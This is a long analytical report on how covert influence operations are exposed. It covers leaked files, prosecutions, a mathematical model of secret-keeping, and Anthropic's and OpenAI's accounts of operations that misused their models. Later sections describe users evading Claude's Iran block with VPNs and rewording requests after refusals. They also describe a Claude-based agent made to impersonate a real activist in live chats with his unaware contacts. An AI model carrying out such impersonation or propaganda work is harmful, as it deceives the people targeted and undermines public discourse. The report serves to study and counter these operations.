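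In a file called "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations", the Social Design Agency summarised 15 publications about Doppelganger, by Meta, the Washington Post and others, as evidence that the West was worried about the project's effectiveness. Rid found a spreadsheet of 163 press reports and a promotional video made for the Presidential Administration that mentioned the name Doppelganger in its first sentence.

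The agency used fact-checkers' work to measure its success. Its analysts chose one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, read everything it posted between January and September 2023, and worked out what share of the debunked stories were the agency's own. They concluded the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended doing more in Italy and Spain.

Rid's explanation is that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. The agency could show the Kremlin a front-page warning about Russian propaganda whether or not any German had changed their mind. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of the same files, concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had turned countermeasures to its own advantage.

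The agency did not welcome every countermeasure. In June 2024 its staff complained that a Facebook ban had made political advertising in Germany impossible. As far as Bouchaud and colleagues know, that ban never existed, so even candid minutes can be wrong about the outside world. The 2024 leak caused more serious trouble. Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official who oversaw the work, demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed-door meetings.

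Zakharova's reaction makes it unlikely that the agency leaked its own files to get more press coverage. Articles about fake websites helped the agency impress its client, but the leaked minutes embarrassed the client.

Under the coding rule, Doppelganger's first signal is "account forensics". The evidence that established who ran it is best coded as "government investigation", because the affidavit came out before the leaked files and traced the operation to named officials.

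### GoLaxy and the claims of a contractor

Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, got a link to the GoLaxy papers from a colleague he trusted. The papers were 399 pages in Mandarin, which he could not read. He didn't want to give the text to an outside company, so he set up a language model on a closed network to translate it. The pages included technical diagrams, large grids of faces and photographs of members of the US Congress.

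His colleague Brett Benson, who reads Mandarin, at first suspected a scam. In *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a recorded discussion, Benson says they later worked out that a disgruntled employee had leaked the papers. Some looked like presentations for potential clients, and one was a strategy paper that openly discussed information warfare against Taiwan and the United States.

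The papers describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of social media data points a day, builds psychological profiles, writes messages to suit them, and maintains invented personas meant to escape detection. GoLaxy claimed to have used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, the papers show that the company had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders.

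GoLaxy denied the claims. Axios could not verify the papers, which were not yet public in August 2025, but the Vanderbilt researchers have since released them. Before going public, the researchers also studied the company's website, which advertised partnerships with the AI company DeepSeek and the computer maker Sugon. The site has since changed.

The papers are much better evidence of what GoLaxy offered than of what it did. Axios reported that GoLaxy had used DeepSeek's model to create personas. Goldstein's account two months later is more cautious. The diagrams showed older kinds of neural network, and he and Benson used the partnerships to infer a move to generative AI. He also could not tell what information the company had collected about the Americans. A row of congressmen's photographs may mean that they were targets, but the company may also have included it to impress buyers.

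The claims of success in Hong Kong and Taiwan come only from the papers, and Benson said nobody had tested them objectively. The party that the campaign opposed in Taiwan won the 2024 presidential election. That doesn't prove the campaign failed, because the party might otherwise have won by more. Benson also could not tell at first whether the papers exaggerated GoLaxy's links to the state. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, set up the company, and the papers list intelligence agencies among its clients.

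Researchers could match the Social Design Agency's cartoons to real advertisements. For GoLaxy, they would need to match the personas to real accounts, and in October 2025 Benson and Goldstein were still working on how to detect such personas. DiResta, who took part in the same discussion, said that Chinese contractors tend to boast in their papers about how many messages they have posted and say little about responses. She also mentioned a Russian contractor that claimed only 1% of its accounts were ever found. The figure would be useful if true, but a contractor selling covert accounts has an incentive to understate it.

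GoLaxy's first signal is coded as "leaked papers" because the researchers have not publicly identified the employee. The company's identity is known, but whether it ran the operations it describes remains "unsettled".

### Tenet Media

In some operations the public material reveals almost nothing. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* of two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, became public at the same time as the Doppelganger affidavit. After Western countries shut RT out in 2022, it created what its editor-in-chief called an "entire empire of covert projects". Prosecutors allege that the two employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, used nearly $10 million to fund and direct a Tennessee company that published videos by conservative commentators. The indictment does not name the company, but reporters identified it from the details as Tenet Media.

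The commentators were real people with audiences of their own, so anyone examining their accounts would have found nothing false about who ran them. Prosecutors say the company's American staff were deceived too, although two founders knew the money came from "the Russians". According to The Cyber Post's account of the charges, the company posted nearly 2,000 videos, which drew about 16 million views on YouTube, and Kalashnikov edited much of the content under a false identity.

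The case therefore relied on evidence of payments and private communications. The Express Tribune's *Two RT employees indicted for funding pro-Russian content operation in US* reports that the payments passed through shell companies in Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. Researchers who study social media cannot trace such payments.

The two defendants face charges of conspiring to launder money and to break the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people doing political work for a foreign sponsor to declare it. The alleged crime is hiding the sponsor, not expressing the opinions. Both defendants were at large when the charges were announced, so the evidence may never be challenged in court. On the evidence so far, "government investigation" is the right code for the attribution.

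### Late, partial and sometimes forged

Leaks usually appear after most of an operation's work is done. Doppelganger had been running for two years before its papers came out, and GoLaxy's claims about Hong Kong concerned events in 2020. The 2026 leak was an exception. It revealed a plan to influence Armenia's parliamentary election of 7 June, and the Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform reported parts of the leak before the vote. The outlet also identified a supposed research institute, the World Center for Strategic Studies, whose website was two months old.

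A leaker also chooses what to include. American material appeared to have been removed from the files Rid studied, and some of the files had no dates or headings, so he had to infer whom the agency had written them for. Many of the 2026 files have no clear author, and the reporters could not always tell whether a plan came from the agency or the Kremlin. Prosecutors also choose what to include, but they have to defend their selection before a judge.

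The Social Design Agency's "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers" lists 73 pieces of disinformation, and its staff forged documents and quotations about a Russian military plane that crashed in January 2024. But forgers can also release genuine papers, as Secondary Infektion did with the British trade documents, so proving that a document is real doesn't establish who released it or why.

These cases are also a poor sample of contractors. Rid called the Social Design Agency "a very soft target" with unprofessional security. Its staff discussed tighter precautions in June 2025, including disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops, yet reporters were reading their private chats less than a year later. Contractors that keep fewer records or protect them better are less likely to appear in a leak.

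## How the chance of exposure depends on the number of people who know

A sponsor can protect a secret by keeping fewer records or by telling fewer people. A campaign run by AI agents would need far fewer people than the St Petersburg troll farm did, so it matters how much risk each extra person adds. The best-known attempt to calculate this is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes built the model to test whether thousands of scientists could keep a hoax secret, but it applies to any group keeping a secret.

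### Grimes's model

Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance p of revealing it in a year, by talking or by blundering, whatever the others do. The group then reveals it at a rate of about Np a year, and the chance that at least one person has revealed it within t years is

1 − exp(−Npt),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the product of the three quantities matters, so 100 people are as risky over one year as ten people over ten years.

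Grimes instead uses the chance that at least one person talks in a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as the yearly rate. This makes almost no difference for small groups. For large groups it lowers the chance of exposure, because the rate cannot exceed 1, so even a million careless people have at most a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

The results of his version also depend on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reworked the model in weeks and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks. Keeping the yearly rate would have given about 37 weeks. The simple formula gives about ten weeks in either unit, so the examples below use it.

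Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out, and solved for p.

| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
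| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret. For PRISM, he used the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. A larger N gives a smaller p, and he preferred to underestimate the risk of exposure. For the same reason he used only the lowest of the three values of p, at which about one person in 245,000 gives the secret away each year. At that rate about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had been faking the Moon landings, the risk would have passed 95% in less than four years.

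### The correction

The original paper contained a mathematical error. Grimes also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die by letting N shrink over time, but he put the changing rate into a formula that holds only for a constant one. His curves for the chance that a secret had come out rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a reader comment on the journal's website, pointed this out three days after publication.

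Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with 1 − exp(−∫φ(s)ds), where the integral adds up the rate φ at every moment s from the start to time t. This did not change his results for groups of constant size, which include all those above.

Influence operations need the corrected form because the number of people who know usually grows, since people who leave a troll farm still remember it. Suppose an agency has 50 desks and replaces all its staff every year. During the third year 150 people know the secret, and the three-year total is 50 + 100 + 150 = 300 person-years of knowing it, compared with 150 for a stable staff of 50. If p is 0.005, the chance of exposure within three years is 78% with the turnover and 53% without it.

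### Calibrating on secrets that came out

Grimes could estimate p only from exposed secrets. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that this sample may be badly biased, since nobody knows how many similar secrets have stayed hidden. Grimes had acknowledged that his p might be too high for this reason, but he thought his other cautious choices more than made up for it.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 100 operations start on the same day, each with 50 staff and a true p of 0.001. After five years about 22 have been exposed, on average after 2.4 years. An analyst who knows only about those 22, and applies Grimes's method to a typical one, will estimate p at about 0.006. This is about six times too high because the calculation leaves out the 78 operations that stayed secret.

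Hagen also objects to how Grimes counts people. Counting a whole workforce is cautious when estimating p because it lowers the estimate, but it raises the predicted chance of exposure when Grimes applies the model to a theory he wants to test. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a faked Moon landing. For 300 people, Grimes's lowest p gives a 5% risk of exposure only after about 42 years. The question of whom to count also arises with PeaceData, whose unwitting freelance writers had no secret to reveal.

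Another of Hagen's points would change the estimate in the opposite direction. Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but people had described the National Security Agency's surveillance before Snowden did. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's own employees also spoke out, and little happened. Snowden brought documents that proved the surveillance. If people often talk without being believed, an estimate based on the time until a successful exposure understates how often they talk. The early Russian reports on the Internet Research Agency also had little effect abroad.

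These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Three cases is also a very small sample, especially when one gives a p 60 times higher than the others. Another reader complained about this in the comments on Grimes's paper, and the editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

The Internet Research Agency gives a much higher p than any of Grimes's cases. The first newspaper report on it appeared 45 days after it registered as a company, and later estimates of its staff range from 400 to 900. The simple formula gives a p of 0.6% to 1.4% a year, more than a thousand times Grimes's lowest value. This figure is rough because the agency was probably smaller in 2013, the first person to describe it had only applied for a job there, and it is one of the best-known cases partly because it was exposed so early.

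### Two hundred staff or five

A p of 0.01, or one person in a hundred each year, is therefore not absurd for a troll farm, though it is an invented figure here. With 200 staff, Np is 2, and the chance that someone reveals the operation within a year is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. With five staff it is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%. (Grimes's own version would give 58% and 5%.)

An operation can also be exposed when investigators notice patterns across accounts or a hacker steals the contractor's files. If these routes add a constant 0.5 a year to the rate of exposure, the chance of exposure within a year becomes 1 − exp(−(Np + 0.5)).

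| People who know | Chance of exposure in a year, from people alone | With traces and leaked files added |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 92% |
| 50 | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 5% | 42% |
| 0 | 0% | 39% |

If people are the only route to exposure, cutting the staff from 200 to five almost removes the risk. Once the other routes are included, the five-person operation still has a 42% chance of exposure, and removing the last five people would lower it only to 39%. Including those routes also shortens the five-person operation's average time until exposure from 20 years to less than two.

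The rate of 0.5 would probably not stay constant. A small team writes fewer reports for hackers to steal and has fewer operators who can make mistakes. But five people with good software might run as many accounts as 200 people did, and leave as many traces on the platforms. According to the CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered*, covert action once had to stay small to remain deniable, but the internet allows similar activities on a much larger scale.

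Traces can also connect one operation to another, which the formula ignores. *Crisis of Secrecy* (De Buchet, 2025) describes how the investigative group Bellingcat used leaked Russian databases to examine the passports of the men suspected of the Salisbury poisoning. Russian military intelligence had been giving its officers consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade. Reporters then looked for the same pattern in other suspected attacks and traced several to the same service. The passport numbers put all of the attacks at risk of exposure, however few people had known about each one.

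### Recruits and planners

Grimes acknowledged that p will vary with how committed people are, but his model gives everyone the same value, which is unrealistic for an influence operation. A recruit who answered a job advertisement may stay for a few months, earn little and dislike the work. A planner may believe in the cause, depend on the sponsor for a career, and face prosecution if the operation is exposed.

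Suppose that 190 of the 200 staff are recruits with a p of 0.0105, and the other ten are planners with a p of 0.0005. The average is still 0.01, and the chance of exposure through people within a year is still 86%. If software replaces all the recruits, the chance of exposure through the ten planners is 0.5%, compared with the 10% that the average p would give. Replacing recruits therefore reduces the risk from insiders by much more than the fall in headcount suggests. The Internet Research Agency fits this pattern, since most of those who talked were commenters.

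However, if only the ten planners know who the sponsor is, replacing the recruits removes many possible first signals but leaves the chance that an insider names the sponsor at 0.5% a year.

The assumption that people decide independently whether to speak is also doubtful. Natalya Lvova's post about her visit to the agency apparently prompted two reporters to apply for jobs there. Once one person has spoken, others may find it easier to speak, or managers may make it harder. Dismissing 190 people could itself lead to exposure, since a disgruntled employee probably leaked the GoLaxy papers.

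### Statistical studies of covert action

The records of American covert action during the Cold War are better than those of online influence operations, because governments have since declassified many of the files. The files can include operations that stayed secret at the time, which catalogues based on news reports would miss.

For her book *Covert Regime Change*, Lindsay O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, searched American archives and presidential libraries. She found 64 covert American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War, and six overt ones. According to War on the Rocks (2019), she concluded that "most operations failed to remain covert". Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that governments could rarely deny their covert operations plausibly, even when the practice was at its height. But a coup involves soldiers, weapons and foreign allies, so these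 findings are weak evidence of how long a network of fake accounts would last.

Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, studied what makes exposure more likely. As Dvir (2020) summarises their work in *Covert Actions & International Relations*, dissenters inside the sponsoring government may leak the operation, powerful allies or rivals may find out about it, and people in the target country may discover it. That discovery should be easier where many people have access to communications technology, because they can compare what they have seen and pass it on.

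To test this, Joseph and Poznansky used a dataset of declassified American military and electoral interventions against governments during the Cold War. They measured communications networks in the target countries in five ways. On all five measures, American leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives when the target had denser networks. The result also held when they changed the statistical model and ran placebo tests, which check whether an effect appears where the theory predicts none. They illustrated the reasoning with cases from national security archives.

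This is good evidence that leaders worried about exposure, but the study measures what leaders chose to do, not how often operations were exposed. Leaders may also have had other reasons to avoid covert action in countries with many telephones and newspapers, although the placebo tests make this less likely. Joseph and Poznansky suggest that Cold War-style covert operations may have ended. Online influence operations clearly continue. They need a well-connected audience, so the networks that help people expose an operation also help it reach them.

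None of these studies tests Grimes's idea that a larger group is more likely to be exposed. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, comes closest. It counts how many American agencies took part in each of 66 covert regime-change operations and finds that those with a moderate number were the most successful. But it measures success, not exposure, and it attributes the failures of larger groups to the difficulty of coordinating them rather than to leaks.

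A covert operation can also be exposed without a leak or a trace. Joseph and Malis (2026) argue that people may infer covert action from the circumstances, for example when a government gets what it wants abroad without visibly doing anything. They expect this suspicion to be strongest where direct evidence rarely comes out. In an influence operation, the equivalent would be Belmark voters blaming Arland because Arland benefits.

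### Estimating how many operations nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish.

The same reasoning works with two lists of influence operations. Suppose one team of investigators has found 40 operations, another has found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all operations, the total is about 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of operations on both, here 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The teams have found 58 different operations between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 that neither has found.

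This calculation assumes that the two teams work independently, but investigators of influence operations often share leads. Suppose the first team tells the second about ten operations that the second would not have found. The second list grows to 40 and the overlap to 22, so the estimate is now 40 × 40 ÷ 22, or about 73. The teams still know about the same 58 operations, but the estimated number of hidden ones has fallen from 42 to 15. The extra overlap came from sharing leads, so it isn't evidence that the teams have found most of the operations that exist.

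Epidemiologists know this problem from studies that combine hospital, police and treatment records. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call a case "precaptured" when one source referred it to another, so the second source did not find it independently. They show that these referrals can seriously bias even the standard models that allow for links between lists. A third list can help, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. But the third list adds little if all three teams rely on the same tips.

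Investigators who find influence operations often give each other leads. Facebook gave DFRLab the names of the first Secondary Infektion accounts, and a tip from OpenAI led Meta to the International Burke Institute network. An analyst could remove such cases from the overlap if investigators always said where their leads came from, but Meta often doesn't in its recent reports. The published catalogues are even less suitable for measuring overlap, because Fulde-Hardy built one of them partly from the Princeton dataset.

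The estimate will also be too low if some operations are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, because the two lists will overlap heavily on the easy ones. It will be too high if the lists overlap little because one team specialises in Russia and the other in China, or if the teams give one operation different names and nobody notices. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, researchers cannot directly test whether the lists are independent or whether every case is equally easy to find.

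Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a related method to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. He looked at how often the European Commission caught the same companies again in later years. Of the 492 companies in the data, 94 had been caught more than once. He estimated that the chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%.

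Ormosi considers these figures an upper limit, because companies that have never been caught are probably better at hiding. Many companies also disappeared from the data after being caught, and he could not tell whether they had stopped fixing prices or had learned to hide it.

Researchers could apply the same method to sponsors of influence operations by following those already exposed, such as the Social Design Agency. Their estimate would probably exceed the true average by more than Ormosi's does, because platforms watch known offenders closely and some of these sponsors don't try very hard to hide.

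## What AI companies see in their own records

A sponsor that replaces its writers with software has fewer people who might reveal the operation, but the company that supplies the software may hold a record of the work. The leading language models are mostly hosted services, which run on the developer's computers and take requests over the internet. The developer receives every prompt and uploaded file, along with details such as the phone number a user registered with. If Arland's planner asks a hosted model in February for the life stories of eighty fishermen, the developer has that request a month before the forum moderator notices an odd phrase about cod.

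As Anthropic explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a social network usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see people planning the campaign, choosing its targets and drafting its material. Anthropic trains automated systems to detect such requests.

The developer loses this advantage once the operation starts posting. It can see that someone asked for 50 tweets, but not which accounts posted them or whether anyone read them. To find out, its investigators have to search the web for matching text, as any outsider would, or rely on data from the platforms and published reporting.

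In May 2024, OpenAI first reported on influence operations it had found in its records. Nimmo, who by then worked there, said that all of them mixed AI-written content with human writing, according to Michigan Public (2024). The operators still struggled to reach real people. At an OpenAI event in June 2026, he and his colleague Albert Zhang described using AI agents in their own investigations to find suspicious patterns.

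### Nine cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of the cases are influence operations, and Anthropic rates most of them on the Brookings Institution's six-step Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further beyond the operation's own accounts.

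| Actor | Task given to Claude | How Anthropic says it began | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts and forged documents around a local radio station | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Ongoing investigations in the region | 2 |
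| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Software to target Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Internal detections | 2 |
| Four users producing content for Russian state media | Articles, translations and on-screen text | Internal detections | None given |
| Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | Internal investigations | 3 |
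| One person in Bangladesh promoting the Awami League party | Batches of invented news | Internal investigations | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, profiles of Iranians, posts | Internal investigations | 2 |
| Unidentified marketer in Kenya | Pro-government tweets in batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| User linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Dossiers, UN testimony and a network of about 300 accounts | Internal investigations | 3 |

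Outsiders supplied the lead in two cases, a continuing regional investigation produced one, and Anthropic's own detections or investigations produced six. Anthropic discloses more about the source of its leads than Meta now does for most of its cases, but it seldom says what anyone saw. "Internal investigations" is as vague as Meta's standard phrase, so under the coding rule the first signal is "undisclosed" in the four cases described that way. The Central African tip gets the same code because Anthropic doesn't say what the researchers had noticed.

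Only three of the nine cases clearly began in an AI company's records, though the true number may well be higher. Two began with "internal detections", and the Kenyan case can also be coded as "AI company records" because OpenAI's tip was about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban.

The ratings are also rough. Anthropic puts the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. The French and Malaysian operations are in Category Two, though they also used several platforms without breaking out. OpenAI reserves Category Three for operations with some sign of a real audience, so by its standard the Bangladeshi operation would be in Category Two as well.

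The Russian state-media case only partly fits the definition of a covert influence operation, because Sputnik and RT publish under their own names. The deception was in passing a claim through a chain of outlets until several seemed to have confirmed it independently. One of the four users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, spread invented allegations about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election.

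### Seventy news sites and a three-minute interval

LKM's 70 or so websites looked like independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and a matching X account for each site. They addressed readers on six continents, particularly in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each with its tone adjusted for its readers. Anthropic says this was when it detected signs of coordination.

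Anyone watching the sites could have seen the same thing, so "account forensics" is the best code for the first signal. Other public traces pointed the same way. The sites were registered from France within ten weeks of each other in mid-2025, and all of them used the same hosting arrangement.

Anthropic's records also contained the instructions used to produce the articles. The operators had Claude rewrite a single news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and add a political angle to stories that had none. They specified the same format and length in each request so that software could publish the results without editing. A reader could suspect that two slanted articles came from one source, but Anthropic could see from the prompts that one customer had requested both.

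Anthropic says it stopped the operation early, before it had built a real audience, but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 commenting accounts were promoting them. The report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December 2025 onward, so this one apparently continued for at least 11 weeks after the September articles.

The records showed who ran the sites but not who was paying. LKM appears to have taken whichever side its customers wanted, and Anthropic suspects that one customer had a stake in the Congo conflict. Anthropic cites a "heavy focus" on the country, but the 318 articles it counted are less than 4% of the total. Better evidence is that most of the fake personas following the network in its first weeks had ties to Congo, and that its Congolese page was the most shared. Anthropic found no sign that a government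 directed the work.

### Iranian staff who named their employers

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. Users at three Iranian institutions got around this with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their job was.

The first worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry and sends cultural attachés abroad. The second belonged to a "cognitive warfare" command room that the provincial Islamic Propaganda Office ran in a seminary in Mashhad. The third was a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to another state propaganda body. Some of their documents had the institution's branding in the footer, and Anthropic confirmed several people's roles from public sources.

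Under the coding rule, naming an employer this way is an operational mistake, since the name alone identifies the sponsor. But it is a different kind of mistake from registering a website in the army's name, because these users wanted a plan for a ministry and had to tell the model which one. The documents included a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence work and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks producing them would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

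Outsiders would have struggled to find these operations at that stage, because much of the work was planning. Some of the output also went to Eitaa, Bale and Rubika, Iranian messaging services that Western platforms cannot inspect. The Mashhad group ran a "content factory" called Catapult, which used dozens of activists in several provinces and promoted its material on more than 100 Iranian channels.

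The plans are better evidence of these institutions' methods and ambitions than of their effects. One plan was to publish in 20 languages, but the sessions Anthropic examined produced material in six. Anthropic saw some of the content on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

### One shared agent for many users

The third case involved the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media. They used an AI agent called "Viktor", built on Claude, which kept long-term memory files for each workspace. The files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing content without someone directing each session.

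The users didn't share account infrastructure or visibly work together, so the usual methods of linking accounts would have had little evidence to work with. But the same playbook appeared in every workspace, and one user had loaded the group's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for the others. Anthropic doesn't say which clue it noticed first, but identical standing instructions are strong evidence of a common organisation. Outsiders saw the Internet Research Agency's daily instructions only because Savchuk copied them, whereas here the developer received the instructions in the ordinary course of running the agent.

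In the most serious part of the operation, someone told the agent in Persian that it was now a particular real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to software. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sorted people there by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history.

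People still ran this campaign, with a committee approving content and correctors passing their work to managers. The approval process and repeated phrases such as "per our contract" suggest central direction, which Anthropic calls likely but could not verify. Anthropic also could not tell how much real engagement the accounts attracted.

### Work reports uploaded to ChatGPT

Several operators used OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly for office work. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes the first example from that year, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement. This person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a programme for silencing critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others.

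OpenAI checked some of these claims against what was visible online. One status report, on a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, on accounts mostly created in the same weeks. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv had 108 views. So few people had seen the hashtag that someone unconnected to the campaign is unlikely to have known it.

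The match with a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian is weaker evidence, because Voice of America's Chinese service had described that campaign in October 2023 and the user could have read about it. Outsiders could not check other claims, such as the forging of American court documents. The user also recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is more believable because it is unflattering.

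OpenAI's June 2026 report on the campaign about data centres and electricity bills also relied on uploaded work reports, which indicated that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One document described the team's plan to build lasting, believable accounts on Facebook. In a second group of accounts, a user called the team's social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The vocabulary suggested a link to the police, but OpenAI could not identify the institution.

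The Russian operation that OpenAI made public in October went further in this direction. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark", after a fake persona named Mia Clark. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These records resemble the Social Design Agency's leaked papers, except that OpenAI had them while the work was still under way.

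In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, Lautman (2026) describes how the operators tricked schools into holding events for use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They also forged "leaked" documents and wrote scripts for fake audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it has so far given an operation it disrupted.

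The operation's Social Research Center in Latin America presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora. Its local staff did not know they worked for a Russian group. OpenAI learned about the arrangement because the operators described it in reports they wrote with ChatGPT. OpenAI noted a possible link to Politology, a remnant of Prigozhin's network, but did not attribute the operation to it. Anthropic linked its Central African case to Politology more firmly.

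### Fake journalists and a borrowed think tank

Some of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 published articles under the names of people who did not exist. One such name in the February report was "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, who was credited with 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research archive had any record of him, and his photograph matched that of a St Petersburg law student. The ChatGPT account behind some of the articles received instructions in Russian from a manager. The investigation began with a lead from Meta, and a published article had already reported that Godsin did not exist.

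October's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes an Iranian operation that used seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the operation's social media comments attracted few likes or replies. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that one of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

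OpenAI judged that false stories in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This fits Nimmo's remark two years earlier about distribution, as does a case in the February report. A Russian user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and different X accounts posted six of them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827.

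Even a small use of ChatGPT can lead investigators to a much larger operation. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how investigators started with AI-generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly an Israeli think tank. None of the articles on the institute's website had come from ChatGPT. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

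Fortune (2026) then contacted people the site listed as experts. One did not know the institute was using her name, and two others had died before it was founded. The institute rejected the accusation and said it was a legitimate think tank. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI could not establish what they knew.

### After a refusal

Models sometimes refused to help. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a six-part plan to discredit Takaichi, which included complaints about immigration and the cost of living. The model declined. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report that covered five main topics from the plan and was clearly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

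Because the account was still open, OpenAI could compare the plan with the result. If it had banned the user immediately after the refusal, it would probably never have seen the status report or known which hashtag to look for. OpenAI does not say whether it left the account open deliberately.

In Anthropic's cases, users usually responded to a refusal with a milder version of the request. The Russian speaker in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants, apparently so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. When Claude objected that a scheme for scoring the radio station's employees was politically biased, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scheme.

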